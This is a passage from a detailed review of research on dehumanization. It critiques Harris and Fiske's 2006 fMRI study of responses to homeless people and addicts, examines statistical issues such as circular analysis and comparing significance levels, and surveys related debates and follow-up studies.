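In a later paper, *Dehumanization after all*, Vaes (2023) challenges Enock and colleagues' conclusion with a different method. Participants rated how typical each trait was of a group and how human the trait was. The correlation between the two ratings shows how far a participant's picture of the group matches that participant's own idea of a human being, so the researcher doesn't have to decide which traits are human. After controlling for how desirable the traits were, Vaes found dehumanization beyond liking and disliking in both of his studies. The disagreement is unresolved, but it shows that the result depends on how researchers establish what "human" means.

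It is also unclear whether trait measures predict harm for the reason the theory gives. An earlier study found that participants who attributed fewer human traits to criminals favored harsher punishments. Brennan, Enock and Over (2024) replicated that finding in *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions*, then varied whether the human traits were desirable. From six studies, they concluded that participants based punishment on the bad traits they saw in criminals, not on a lack of human traits.

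The Ascent scale may also partly measure dislike, because placing a group near the apes is an obvious way to insult it. Its ratings correlate with dislike at about .5 to .6, much more strongly than with the subtle measures, so dislike and blatant dehumanization share about 25 to 36 percent of their variance. Bruneau and colleagues argue that the two are still distinct. People are fond of dogs but see them as having lesser minds, and they can dislike an arrogant colleague while recognizing that he is brilliant.

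The Ascent scale also predicts some attitudes that dislike does not fully explain. Kteily and colleagues asked 130 Americans what share of visas Arabs should receive, and told them about police who arrested an Arab teenager for shoplifting but sent his White accomplice home. Participants who rated Arabs as less evolved allotted them fewer visas and felt less sympathy for the teenager, even after the researchers controlled for dislike. However, the researchers measured dislike only by asking participants to rate how warm or cold they felt toward Arabs. If that single rating missed some of the dislike, the Ascent scale may have measured the rest.

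Evidence from research on children does not depend on this kind of statistical adjustment. *A Process Account of Dehumanization* describes two studies in which researchers assigned three- to six-year-olds to arbitrary groups and tested whether they understood that another person can hold a false belief. Children liked the other group less than their own well before they could pass the test, but only those with some understanding of false beliefs also rated the other group as less human. If both ratings measured only dislike, the two biases should have appeared together.

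### Seeing victims as human and subhuman at once

Propaganda about the victims of genocide seems to show dehumanization at its most extreme. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith has collected many examples, including Nazi descriptions of Jews as rats and lice. He argues that people who dehumanize others see them as having a subhuman essence beneath a human appearance.

But the same propaganda also describes its targets in terms that make sense only for humans, such as "traitor." Over uses examples from single texts to argue that this mix doesn't just reflect differences between writers, with some dehumanizing Jews and others merely hating them. In *The Jewish World Plague*, published in 1939, Hermann Esser called Jews weeds, parasites and worms, but also swindlers, thieves and deceivers. Smith uses the term "paradox of dehumanization" for the way perpetrators seem to regard their victims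 as human and subhuman at the same time.

Smith accepts that people see their victims as both human and subhuman. In work from 2016, he argues that this contradiction makes the victims seem so threatening. Something that looks human but is thought to be subhuman is uncanny, and people find it horrifying. Harriet Over objects that cartoon animals also combine human and nonhuman qualities without horrifying anyone. She asks what evidence could show that people do not hold the two beliefs together, since describing victims as human and describing them as subhuman now both count in the theory's favor.

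Vaes and colleagues avoid the paradox by treating humanity as a matter of degree. Someone can see a group as less rational or less civilized than others while still recognizing its members as human, so calling them both cunning and uncivilized is not contradictory. *A Process Account of Dehumanization* adds that people must detect a mind before they can deny some of its capacities. Defining dehumanization this way makes the idea coherent but weaker. Thinking that a group is somewhat less refined than one's own is a common prejudice and does not by itself explain why anyone would support murdering its members.

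Another possible answer is that "human" has more than one meaning. People sometimes say that a cruel man is not truly human without doubting his species. *Normative dehumanization and the ordinary concept of a true human* (2023) separates this value judgment from dehumanization as a description. Across four studies, the value judgment was distinct from dislike, and it predicted hostility between groups. A propagandist could therefore believe that Jews were human in the descriptive sense, and so capable of treason, while denying that they were human in the sense that earns respect. In that case, calling them subhuman would not show that he failed to recognize that they had minds.

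Comparing people to animals does not always express contempt either. Over notes that Rwandan propagandists called Tutsis snakes, but American revolutionaries chose a rattlesnake to represent themselves. She argues that propagandists use words like "lice" because they convey several insults at once, including that a group is dirty, dangerous and all alike. Vaes and colleagues agree that such comparisons need not be dehumanizing, but think that calling people lice also conveys that they are lesser humans who do not deserve humane treatment. In *Commentary on Over (2021)*, Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021) accept many of Over's points but argue that she criticizes an exaggerated version of what researchers claim.

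### Cruelty that depends on the victim's mind

The psychologist Paul Bloom and the philosopher Kate Manne question whether dehumanization explains cruelty at all. In Over's account of their argument, people kill rats, but they do not force one rat to watch another die, or humiliate a rat in public as a warning to the rest. Abusers do these things to people because they know their victims can feel grief, fear and shame.

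Suppose a torturer makes a prisoner bark like a dog in front of other prisoners. This is humiliating only because everyone present knows the prisoner is not a dog. The torturer chose the punishment for its effect on the prisoner's mind, so he is neither overlooking nor denying that mind. He may diminish it in some respects, perhaps by thinking the prisoner stupid or wicked, but he must believe that the prisoner can feel shame. Shame is one of the secondary emotions that people supposedly don't attribute to groups they infrahumanize.

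Disregard fits better, though not perfectly. The commuter who knows that the homeless man is miserable and does not care would be no happier if the man suffered more. The torturer wants the prisoner to suffer, and pays close attention to the prisoner's feelings in order to make them worse. His state is almost the opposite of the one Harris and Fiske describe, yet they have suggested that dehumanized perception may make torture easier.

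Vaes and colleagues reply that few researchers claim that dehumanization always causes harm, or that all harm involves dehumanization. Some studies suggest that people dehumanize victims after harming them, to justify the harm. Dehumanization may also matter more for some kinds of violence than for others. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham found in 2017 that people who thought sweatshop workers had less capacity to plan and to feel love or pain were more willing to accept sweatshop labor. They also found that thinking about a potential victim's mind increased violence that people considered morally justified. Someone who profits from suffering may find it easier not to think about it, but to want to punish a wrongdoer, a person must believe that the wrongdoer has a guilty mind.

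Over objects to the reply that dehumanization leads to harm only sometimes. She points out that its defenders have written papers with titles such as "How dehumanisation promotes harm," and asks them to specify what evidence would prove them wrong. Still, separating the kinds of violence narrows the dispute. Bloom and Manne's examples are strong evidence against explaining humiliation by a failure to notice minds, but such a failure could still explain neglect, which homeless people commonly experience from passersby.

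### Mental-state language in Nazi propaganda

The debate over atrocities has relied mostly on selected quotations. Landry, Orr and Mere (2022), in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, used word counts instead. They extracted the passages about Jews from 140 pieces of Nazi propaganda in an online archive of English translations, then counted words for two aspects of mind. "Agency" words, such as "plan" and "think," refer to thought and intention. "Experience" words, such as "hurt" and "enjoy," refer to sensation and emotion. They reasoned that if denying people's minds helps make mass murder possible, such words should have become less common in the years before the Holocaust. They dated the start of the Holocaust to July 1941, when German forces began murdering Jewish civilians indiscriminately.

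For each kind of word, they fitted this equation to the monthly figures:

y = b₀ + b₁t + b₂E + b₃A + e

Here y is the proportion of words of that kind in a given month, and t counts the months from November 1927. E is 0 before July 1941 and 1 from then on, and A counts the months since July 1941. b₀ is the starting level, b₁ is the trend before the Holocaust, b₂ is any sudden jump when it began, b₃ is the change in trend afterward, and e is random variation.

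Experience words about Jews declined before the Holocaust (b₁ = −0.004, p = .032), while agency words showed no significant trend. When the Holocaust began, agency words jumped by 0.47 (p = .04), but experience words did not change significantly. Words such as "plans" and "evil" became more common. The researchers expected experience words to decline if dehumanization weakens moral concern. They suggest that the later rise in agency words reflects "demonization," in which propagandists portrayed Jews as both intelligent and morally subhuman.

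The rise in agency words may not have been specific to passages about Jews. In passages from the same propaganda that were not about Jews, agency words jumped by 0.45, almost exactly as much. Wartime propaganda may have discussed everyone's plans more. After the jump, the trend in agency words turned downward in the other passages and upward in passages about Jews, although this upward change narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .064).

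The earlier decline in experience words has more support. Both kinds of mental-state words became more common in the passages that were not about Jews, so the decline was not part of a general trend. Negative emotion words about Jews showed no trend before the Holocaust, which makes growing hostility a less likely explanation. But only 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyze, and a larger share of months was missing before the Holocaust (81 percent) than after it began (44 percent). The researchers describe their results as suggestive. They did not correct for running many tests, the effects were small, and one person selected the passages.

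Even a reliable count would not show how the words are used. The dictionary treats "hatred" as an experience word, so a passage about how much Jews hate Germans scores as attributing feelings to Jews. It does attribute feelings to them, but it also encourages readers to fear them. The counts also describe what propagandists published, which may differ from what they or their readers thought. People who spent years writing about Jewish conspiracies were not overlooking Jewish minds. If they dehumanized Jews, it was by denying them feelings that deserved sympathy, or by refusing to care about those feelings.

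### What a measure of unprompted thought could detect

Harris and Fiske did not ask participants about minds during their scan. If a weak mPFC signal does indicate that a person is not thinking about a mind, a scan like theirs could provide direct evidence of overlooking, by showing that perceivers spontaneously think about a businessman's mind but not a homeless man's.

A weak signal in a brain scan would not show why a participant did not think about a homeless man's mind. The participant may have overlooked it, but someone who believed the man had no mind would presumably not think about it either. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to ask participants what the man feels. A participant who readily answers that he is cold and lonely was overlooking his mind rather than denying that it exists.

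Diminishing and disregarding have no clear connection with the strength of the signal. A commuter who wonders whether the man is too drunk to feel ashamed is diminishing his mind, but she is also thinking about it. One who sees that he is miserable and walks on has also thought about his mind. Either might produce as strong a signal as a commuter who stops to help, and so might the torturer watching his prisoner bark. The strength of the signal would therefore be no evidence of respect, concern or contempt.

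## The 2006 experiment and its statistics

Harris and Fiske ran two studies with Princeton undergraduates. In the first, 10 students in the scanner looked at photographs of people from eight social groups. In the second, 12 students looked at pictures of objects that evoke the same emotions as those groups.

### Choosing the photographs

The experiment represented each quadrant of the stereotype content model with two groups: middle-class Americans and Olympic athletes for pride, rich people and business professionals for envy, elderly and disabled people for pity, and homeless people and drug addicts for disgust.

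To choose the photographs, the researchers had 254 undergraduates rate 80 candidates on paper. Each student saw about a third of them and rated how much pride, envy, pity and disgust each picture made them feel, from 1 ("none at all") to 5 ("extreme"). The researchers kept a picture only if students rated its predicted emotion significantly higher than the other three.

Students also rated the remaining pictures for visual complexity, arousal, aesthetic appeal, quality, and intensity of expression. The disgust pictures differed from the others only in visual complexity (t = 3.08). Harris and Fiske do not say whether the disgust pictures were more or less complex, and they describe no adjustment for the difference. The composition of the photographs could therefore explain some of the difference in brain response. For example, a cluttered street scene may hold attention differently from a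 portrait of an executive.

The number of photographs participants saw is not entirely clear. The published paper gives it as 48 but also describes six runs of 10 photographs, which makes 60, the number in an earlier draft by Harris and Fiske. One of the paper's correlations fits 48 better, because it seems to use 120 ratings, which is what 10 participants would produce by rating 12 disgust pictures each.

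### What participants did in the scanner

Each photograph appeared for six seconds. Participants then had two seconds to choose, on a new screen, which of the four emotions they had felt most. After that they looked at a green cross for 12 seconds, and the cross turned red for a second before the next photograph.

Participants had practiced the task with photographs of landscapes, so when they saw a homeless man in a photograph, they knew they would have to name what they felt. The scans therefore recorded people examining their own emotions rather than passively viewing pictures, and some emotions may take more thought to identify than others.

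Participants chose the predicted emotion for 83 percent of the pity pictures, 70 percent of the pride pictures, 64 percent of the disgust pictures and 52 percent of the envy pictures. Guessing would have produced 25 percent. They chose an emotion other than disgust for about a third of the photographs of homeless people and addicts. Harris and Fiske grouped the scans by predicted emotion, so the disgust condition includes these trials. If disgust weakens the mPFC response, including them should have made the predicted result harder to find.

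### Brain responses to people

The researchers used the cross as the baseline and looked for voxels where the average response to each kind of picture was significant at the .01 level. A t value large enough to meet that threshold would occur only 1 percent of the time if there were no real response.

The pride (t = 3.48, 29 voxels), envy (t = 4.89, 427 voxels) and pity (t = 4.40, 31 voxels) pictures produced significant activity in the mPFC, but the disgust pictures did not. Harris and Fiske wrote that this analysis "completely supported the dehumanization hypothesis."

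The voxel counts exaggerate the differences between emotions because they measure how many voxels passed the threshold, not how strongly each one responded. Envy activated almost 14 times as many voxels as pity, although its t value was only slightly higher.

The disgust pictures produced significant activity in the left insula (t = 6.69, 318 voxels), a region of cortex folded deep inside the brain, and in the right amygdala (t = 3.72, 22 voxels), a small structure often active in response to threats. The researchers considered this consistent with disgust. According to a footnote, however, the other three kinds of pictures activated the same areas relative to the cross. In a direct comparison, only the disgust pictures raised amygdala activity above the other conditions, but the disgust and envy pictures both raised insula activity, so the insula result does not distinguish responses to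 homeless people from responses to rich people.

### Brain responses to objects

The second study tested whether the emotions alone could activate the mPFC. Its 12 participants saw eight emotional pictures, two for each emotion, mixed with neutral ones. Each emotional picture appeared three times, for four seconds each time.

The disgusting objects, vomit and an overflowing toilet, produced no significant mPFC activity, and neither did the objects that evoked pride or pity. The objects that evoked envy, a stack of money and a sports car, activated five voxels in the mPFC (t = 3.13, with a cutoff of 3.11). The paper's abstract nevertheless states that no objects activated the mPFC.

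Harris and Fiske attribute the five voxels to participants thinking about the money's owner. By that reasoning, the collapsed building should have made participants think of victims and activated the mPFC too. The five voxels were barely above the cutoff, so they could also be a chance result.

The researchers had suggested that the mPFC response to low-low groups might be no greater than the response to objects. They report no statistical test of this. Such a test would have been difficult to interpret, because one group of students saw the people and another saw the objects, for different lengths of time.

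### How the authors described the finding

Harris and Fiske concluded cautiously that low-low groups "may be perceived as less than human," and that this kind of evidence could help explain atrocities "if replicated and extended." They described a "relative lack of mPFC activation" and, in a footnote, described the disgust pictures as "failing to activate the mPFC as much as the others."

But elsewhere in the same discussion, they refer to "the absence of the typical neural signature for social cognition." This stronger description spread quickly. Jarrett (2006), in *Seeing others as less than human*, a news item for the British Psychological Society, reported that pictures of homeless people and addicts "failed to trigger activity" in the mPFC. The paper's numbers support a relative lack of activity, but not an absence of it.

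### A weaker signal, not an absent one

The paper's third table lists the highest t value for each emotion, including disgust, in two sets of mPFC voxels. One set contains the 14 voxels that pride, envy and pity pictures all activated. The other contains the 432 voxels that at least one of these three types of picture activated.

| Pictures | Highest t, 14 shared voxels | Highest t, all 432 voxels | Printed effect size, shared voxels | Printed effect size, all voxels |
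|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy | 4.27 | 4.89 | .50 | .57 |
| Pride | 3.96 | 4.03 | .47 | .47 |
| Pity | 3.55 | 4.39 | .41 | .52 |
| Disgust | 2.79 | 3.06 | .30 | .34 |

The cutoff for t depends on the degrees of freedom, which here are one fewer than the number of participants. With 9 degrees of freedom, t must exceed 3.25 to be significant at the .01 level and 2.26 at the .05 level. The highest values for disgust fall between these cutoffs, so photographs of homeless people and addicts raised the signal in part of the mPFC above its level during the cross, and the increase would be significant at the more common .05 level.

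The size of this response is very uncertain. At the voxel with a t of 2.79, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about a fifth of the estimated response to nearly double it. The true response there could be very small, or as strong as the response to the other pictures.

The printed effect sizes appear to be wrong, although the error does not change the ranking. They are values of partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation in the signal the pictures account for, after setting aside other sources of variation. The usual formula for a test of this kind is:

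partial eta squared = t² / (t² + degrees of freedom)

For disgust in the shared voxels, this gives 7.78 / (7.78 + 9), or .46, but the paper reports .30. All eight values in the table fit the formula if the degrees of freedom are 18 instead of 9. Eighteen would be correct for comparing two separate groups of 10 people, so the calculation may have treated the pictures and the cross as if different people had seen them.

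*Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) includes an example in which the same two sets of scores give an effect size of .26 if they come from different people and .71 if they come from the same people. Using 9 degrees of freedom raises the values for the shared voxels to .64 for pride, .67 for envy, .58 for pity and .46 for disgust.

The results for pride are also inconsistent. The text gives a t of 3.48 for the pride pictures, but the table gives 3.96 for the shared voxels, which all lie inside the area that the pride pictures activated. Either 3.48 is not the highest value in that area or one of the numbers is wrong.

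### Why "significant" and "not significant" may not differ

The hypothesis requires a weaker mPFC response to low-low groups than to the others. Finding that only three of the four responses pass a threshold does not show this, because the fourth may have missed it narrowly.

Even a large gap in significance between two results can be unremarkable. The blog post *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) describes a hypothetical experiment run twice, with one result significant at p = .005 and the other far from significant at p = .2. These correspond to effects 2.81 and 1.28 standard errors above zero, a difference of 1.53. Because both results are uncertain, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of either result. The difference is therefore only 1.1 times its own standard error, which could easily happen by chance.

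Neuroscientists often conclude that two effects differ because one is significant and the other is not, without testing the difference itself. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, examined 513 papers from five leading journals. In 157 of them, the researchers had reason to compare two effects. Seventy-eight of these papers tested the difference correctly, and 79 made this mistake at least once. *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study* (Poldrack, Fletcher and colleagues, 2008) warns against the same mistake, which the neuroscientist Richard Henson had named the "imager's fallacy" in 2005 because it is so common in brain imaging.

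Researchers can avoid the mistake by allowing for an undecided category. In *An Antidote to the Imager's Fallacy*, de Hollander, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2014) call a brain region "in limbo" if its activity does not differ significantly from either baseline or the activity of clearly active regions. They developed the idea for comparing regions, but it also applies to comparing kinds of pictures within one region. At the .01 level, the disgust response did not differ significantly from baseline. A direct test is needed to determine whether it differed significantly from the other responses.

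### The direct comparison and the problem of pity

Harris and Fiske ran a direct test, but their two accounts of it are hard to reconcile. For each emotion, they multiplied the response by three and subtracted the responses to the other three emotions. A negative result means the response was below the average of the other three.

The main text reports that this comparison revealed no mPFC activity above threshold for disgust. This may mean only that the disgust pictures evoked no more activity than the rest, which would also be true if all four responses were equal. But footnote 6 describes the comparison for disgust as significant, which suggests that the response was below average. Neither passage gives a t value.

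According to the footnote, the comparison was also significant for pity. This can happen when the responses to envy and pride are high. Suppose the responses are 6 for envy, 5 for pride, 3 for pity and 2 for disgust. The result is then (3 × 2) − (6 + 5 + 3) = −8 for disgust and (3 × 3) − (6 + 5 + 2) = −4 for pity, so both are negative. By this test, elderly and disabled people also evoked an unusually weak response, although the theory does not predict that people dehumanize them.

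The researchers reply that the disgust pictures were the only ones that also failed to produce significant activity relative to the cross, and that disgust had the smallest effect size. The first reason again relies on comparing significance levels. The researchers also suggest that the pity result fits an earlier model of Fiske's, in which people think of others as individuals to varying degrees. If so, the scans may show a gradual decline in activity from envied to pitied to despised groups, with no sharp line between groups people see as human and groups they do not.

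Comparing disgust with pity alone would have been more informative, since both conditions show people in difficult circumstances. The paper does not report that comparison, but the t values in its table allow a rough estimate. Using a formula that Lakens gives for the spread of differences, and assuming that responses varied equally across participants for each emotion, the t value for the difference between two emotions is:

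t = (t₁ − t₂) / √(2(1 − r))

Here t₁ and t₂ are the t values for the two emotions, and r is the correlation across participants between the responses to them. A high r means that participants who responded strongly to one kind of picture also responded strongly to the other. If r is .5, the difference from disgust in the shared voxels has a t of 0.76 for pity, 1.17 for pride and 1.48 for envy. None of these reaches 2.26, the cutoff for significance at the .05 level.

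The result depends heavily on r. The difference from disgust would be significant if r were above about .79 for envy, .87 for pride or .94 for pity. Correlations that high are possible because the researchers subtracted the same cross periods from every condition, so anything unusual in a participant's signal during the cross affects all four responses. The estimate is also rough because the highest t values may come from different voxels. The published numbers are therefore not enough to determine whether the disgust response was reliably weaker, and the evidence is least secure for the most important comparison, the one with pity.

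### Voxels that favor the other emotions

The researchers' second reason for treating disgust as special was its small effect size, but they measured that effect in voxels they had selected for responding to pride, envy or pity pictures.

This kind of selection distorts a comparison because every voxel's signal contains noise. Some voxels pass the threshold partly because noise happened to raise their response to the pictures used in the selection. When researchers measure the response again in the same data, that noise still inflates it. Statisticians call this circular analysis or "double dipping."

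In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues demonstrated the effect with simulated scans. They created a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. They then selected voxels that responded more to A than to D, and used the same data to compare A with B. The region should have appeared more active for A in about 5 of 100 simulations, but it did in 20. They also found at least one circular analysis in 42 percent of the 134 fMRI papers they checked from leading journals in 2008.

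In the 2006 study, the way voxels were selected guaranteed that disgust would rank last in both columns of the table. A voxel counted as shared only if its t was above 3.25 for pride, envy and pity, so the highest value for each of those emotions had to exceed 3.25. The highest value for disgust could not, because the disgust pictures had produced no significant mPFC activity. The same holds for the wider set of 432 voxels, which includes every voxel that any of the three emotions activated. Disgust's rank therefore adds nothing to the original finding, and the table is informative only about how close disgust came to the cutoff.

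Envy pictures activated 427 of the 432 voxels in the wider set, so the set is almost entirely a map of the response to rich people and business professionals.

The bias may not account for the whole difference. If the signal during the cross happened to be low in a voxel, the response to every kind of picture would look stronger there, so the selection probably inflated the disgust response too, though less than the others. The researchers could have avoided the bias by choosing the voxels from separate data, as Mitchell, Macrae and Banaji had done a year earlier when they checked their result in voxels from a previous experiment.

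### The threshold and the number of tests

Kriegeskorte and colleagues estimate that a typical scan has around 100,000 voxels. If a researcher tests each one at the .01 level, about 1,000 will appear active by chance even if there is no real effect. Neighboring voxels also share noise, particularly after smoothing, which blurs each voxel's signal with that of its neighbors. False positives can therefore form clusters that look like real activity.

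Researchers usually correct for testing many voxels at once by requiring a higher t value or a minimum cluster size. In their guidelines, Poldrack and colleagues consider it essential that researchers explain how they dealt with this problem. Harris and Fiske, writing two years before those guidelines, smoothed their images but describe no correction. They had predicted activity in the mPFC, so they did not need to correct for the whole brain when testing that prediction. But the mPFC is large, and correcting for all the voxels within it would still have raised the cutoff.

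The finding depends on the significance cutoff. All four kinds of pictures produced significant mPFC activity at the .05 level, but only the envy pictures did at the .001 level, where the cutoff is 4.78. The predicted pattern, in which all but the disgust pictures reach significance, appears only for cutoffs between 3.06 and 4.03, judging by the highest values in the table. The researchers applied the .01 level to their imaging results generally, and nothing in the paper suggests that they chose it to produce this pattern.

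Maps that show only significant voxels exaggerate the difference between disgust and the other emotions. The paper's images mark areas of mPFC activity for pride, envy and pity but none for disgust, although the disgust response came close to the significance threshold. *Go Figure*, a paper on presenting brain images, recommends fading weaker responses gradually instead of hiding them. It shows that results with very different patterns of weak activity can produce identical maps when everything below the threshold is hidden.

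### Ten participants

Harris and Fiske acknowledged that 10 participants was fewer than most social psychology studies use. They argued that their repeated-measures design compensated for this because every participant saw all four kinds of pictures.

Repeated measures make a small study more sensitive. The tutorial *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments* gives an invented example in which 10 people recognize words after seeing either a related or an unrelated word. They are 17 milliseconds faster on average after a related word. Speeds vary widely from person to person, with standard deviations above 50 milliseconds, but slow people tend to be slow in both conditions. The differences between each person's two average times therefore have a standard deviation of only 17.7 milliseconds. This gives a significant t of about 3.0, compared with about 0.7 if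 the same times had come from two separate groups of 10 people.

Comparing each student with himself or herself removes differences between students, such as one brain producing a generally stronger signal than another. This helps most when directly comparing kinds of pictures, such as those that evoke disgust with those that evoke pity, but the paper's main argument relies on comparing each kind with the cross.

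The design also cannot make up for the small sample when the important result is a failure to reach significance. If the average response and its variation stay the same, t grows with the square root of the number of participants, while the cutoff for significance falls slightly. The disgust response would then have become significant at the .01 level with 13 participants instead of 10 in the shared voxels, and with 11 in the wider set. A larger sample might have produced a weaker average response, but a nonsignificant result that could reverse with one to three more students is not good evidence that a response is absent. Later studies with more participants provide a better test.

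Measuring each student many times does not make the sample more representative. Ten students from one university may not respond to homeless people as other Americans do, and students who see the same pictures can differ in which ones affect them.

The photographs are also a sample. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, point out that standard fMRI analyses treat all pictures in a category as if they evoked the same response, so the results strictly apply only to the pictures that participants saw. Westfall and colleagues reanalyzed several datasets, allowing for differences between pictures, and found that the standard method had inflated the test statistics by 50 to 200 percent in most of them.

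In their simulations, the inflation was smaller with fewer participants and larger with fewer pictures. The 2006 study had few participants, which limits this particular problem, but a few unusually expressive or distant photographs of homeless people could still have influenced the result. The object study is more vulnerable because it represented all disgusting objects with one picture of vomit and one of a toilet.

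## Follow-up studies and replications

Harris and Fiske made their 2006 conclusion conditional on replication. In a direct replication, new participants would see photographs of the same groups and answer the same question about emotions, and researchers would test whether the mPFC responds less to low-low groups than to the others. None of the experiments below does all of this. Several are conceptual replications, which test the same idea with a different task or measure. The rest are extensions, which address a new question, such as whether changing the task can increase the mPFC response.

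### Guessing what a stranger likes to eat

The original team came closest to repeating the result. Harris and Fiske (2007), in *Social groups that elicit disgust are differentially processed in mPFC*, scanned participants as they looked at photographs of people and either estimated each person's age or guessed their food preferences. Guessing a preference takes at least a little mentalizing because a preference is a mental state, whereas a viewer can estimate age from a face without considering the person's mind.

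Low-low groups again evoked less mPFC activity than the other groups, which makes the study a conceptual replication. mPFC activity increased when participants guessed food preferences rather than judged age. Harris and Fiske added in 2011 that this increase was significant for low-low groups in both the mPFC and the superior temporal sulcus (STS), a groove along the side of the brain that also tends to respond during mentalizing.

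The weak response is therefore not fixed. Participants can evidently think about a homeless man's tastes when asked, which fits a failure to notice his mind better than a belief that he has none. But judging anyone's taste in food requires mentalizing, so activity would probably have risen for every group. Showing that the question counteracts dehumanization would require a larger increase for low-low groups than for the others. Harris and Fiske's abstract describes only a general increase, which could leave the original gap unchanged.

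They called the food question "individuating," meaning that it makes people think of someone as a particular person rather than a member of a category. *The neural origins of superficial and individuated judgments* uses a stricter definition, in which an individuated judgment relies on knowledge of the particular person. Inferring that Evan is aggressive because he likes fighting is individuated, but inferring it because he is male is not. By that definition, guessing a stranger's favorite food from a photograph is not individuated either, because a participant might rely on a stereotype, such as associating homeless people with soup kitchens and guessing that a homeless man likes soup.

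The 2007 study also found that judgments about groups seen as low in both warmth and competence engaged a different part of the mPFC than the same judgments about pitied, envied and admired groups. If so, the mPFC is still active when people look at a homeless person, and researchers who measure only one part of it may miss activity in another.

Harris and Fiske cite a second experiment from 2007 as evidence that the effect is reliable. In *Regions of the MPFC differentially tuned to social and nonsocial affective evaluation*, Harris, McClure and colleagues showed participants pictures of positive and negative people and objects. Participants judged either if each picture was positive or negative, or if it showed a person. An area toward the front of the mPFC was more active for positive people than for negative ones.

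This is weaker support, because viewers can see people negatively without seeing them as cold, incompetent or less than human. The result could also occur if the region responds more to people the viewer likes. The 2006 data count against the simplest version of that explanation, because the strongest response was to rich people and business professionals, who are respected but not liked according to the stereotype content model.

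### Describing a day in someone's life

In 2011 Harris and Fiske looked for dehumanized perception in what people wrote. They gave each of 119 undergraduates a photograph of one person and 15 lines to describe a day in that person's life. Two photographs represented each quadrant of the stereotype content model, and those for the low-warmth, low-competence quadrant showed a homeless woman and a male drug addict.

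Two coders then sorted the words, counting "drink" as a plain description of an action, "guzzle" as an interpretation of it, and "quench" as a mental-state verb because it refers to something inside the person. Participants used significantly fewer mental-state verbs for the low-low photographs than for the others (t = 2.52). The descriptions did not differ significantly in length, adjectives or the other kinds of verbs.

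This is more direct evidence than a scan, but the coding scheme limits it. Harris and Fiske's example of an adjective is "thirsty," which also names an internal state. A student who wrote that the homeless woman was lonely and ashamed would have attributed feelings to her without using a mental-state verb. The number of adjectives did not differ between groups.

The students may also have known less about how homeless people and addicts spend their days. They rated both groups as less familiar than the others, and someone who cannot imagine a stranger's day may resort to listing visible actions. The statistics for length imply that only 97 of the 119 participants contributed to that comparison, or about 24 per quadrant.

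After writing, the students rated the person in the photograph. They rated low-low people as less warm, competent, intelligent and articulate, and said it was harder to infer what was on their minds. But they did not rate them significantly lower on complex emotions, self-awareness, or control over their situation. The difference in how "typically human" low-low people seemed was not significant (p = .09). Harris and Fiske summarize this as significantly lower ratings on 10 of 14 dimensions, but the 10 include typical humanity and "ups and downs in life," and low-low people scored higher on the latter.

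If the students did dehumanize these people, they did so without denying them complex feelings. They were more like a commuter who has not thought about a homeless man but would readily say, if asked, that he is cold.

Harris and Fiske then scanned another 20 students as they viewed 60 photographs for half a second each, with no other task. This tests spontaneous thought better than the 2006 experiment, in which participants had to name an emotion. Afterward the students rated every photograph on the 10 dimensions, and the researchers searched for voxels where the signal rose or fell with each student's own ratings.

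They found such voxels for seven of the dimensions, but none of the areas they list is in the mPFC. The right anterior insula was less active when students looked at people they rated as warmer. The STS was more active for people whose minds seemed easy to understand and for people who seemed familiar, but less active for people who seemed similar to the student.

If mPFC activity indicates that a viewer is considering a person's mind, one might expect it to vary with how easily the viewer can get into that person's head. The mPFC's absence from the list is only weak evidence against that interpretation, because a mind that is hard to read may take more thought. The paper does not report the more obvious test, a comparison of the mPFC response to the four kinds of photographs, although it had twice as many participants as the 2006 study.

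### Hostile sexism and sexualized women

Fiske also extended the idea to people who attract attention. In her 2009 abstract for a Social and Affective Neuroscience Society (SANS) conference, she described the response to homeless people as "avoidance-related dehumanization," in which people see no value in someone and so have no need to think of that person as an individual. She contrasted this with an "approach-related" kind.

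Cikara, Eberhardt and Fiske (2011), in *From Agents to Objects*, studied the second kind with photographs of sexualized and clothed men and women, and measured participants' hostile sexism, or antagonism toward women. In a reaction-time test, participants paired the photographs with verbs in the first person, such as "handle," or the third person, such as "handles," which makes the woman the one who acts. Men with higher hostile sexism were quicker to pair sexualized women with the first person and clothed women with the third person than the reverse. Female participants did not show this pattern.

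Men with higher hostile sexism had less mPFC activity when looking at photographs of sexualized women, but not at the other photographs. Scientific American's *Women as Sex Objects*, which reported an early presentation of the results, gives the sample as 21 men. It quotes Fiske as saying that the men did not literally take the women for objects, and that the scans offered a "scientific metaphor."

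This study connected the mPFC response to the viewer's own attitudes, whereas the 2006 scans could not show whether the participants with the weakest response were also the most prejudiced. However, the sample of 21 people was small for a correlation and, by the standard approximation, had at least an 80 percent chance of detecting one only if the true value was about .6 or higher. Sexualized women are also not a low-low group, so the finding does not confirm the original one.

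### Homeless people with a past

Anne Krendl, a psychologist now at Indiana University, has run several independent studies of stigma, meaning a trait that discredits someone in others' eyes. For *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2006), Krendl, Macrae and colleagues showed 22 people 640 photographs of faces. Half showed people who were obese, unattractive, transgender or had facial piercings, and the rest showed people without these traits. Participants judged either whether they liked each person or whether the person was male or female. The next day, they rated how disgusting each face was.

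Activity in the amygdala, left insula, anterior cingulate and lateral prefrontal cortex rose with the disgust ratings. This partly matches the amygdala and insula activity that Harris and Fiske reported. The analysis tested only for increases in activity with disgust, so it did not test whether the mPFC became less active. The photographs also did not represent homeless people or addicts.

*Does context matter in evaluations of stigmatized individuals?* (Krendl, Moran and Ambady, 2012) bears more directly on the claim. The researchers scanned 16 people who read a sentence about how someone had become homeless, then saw a photograph of that person and had to form an impression of him. In half of the stories the person was responsible for becoming homeless, for example because he had been caught embezzling. In the other half he was not, for example because his company had cut jobs. Different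 participants saw the same photograph with different stories, so the pictures could not explain the results.

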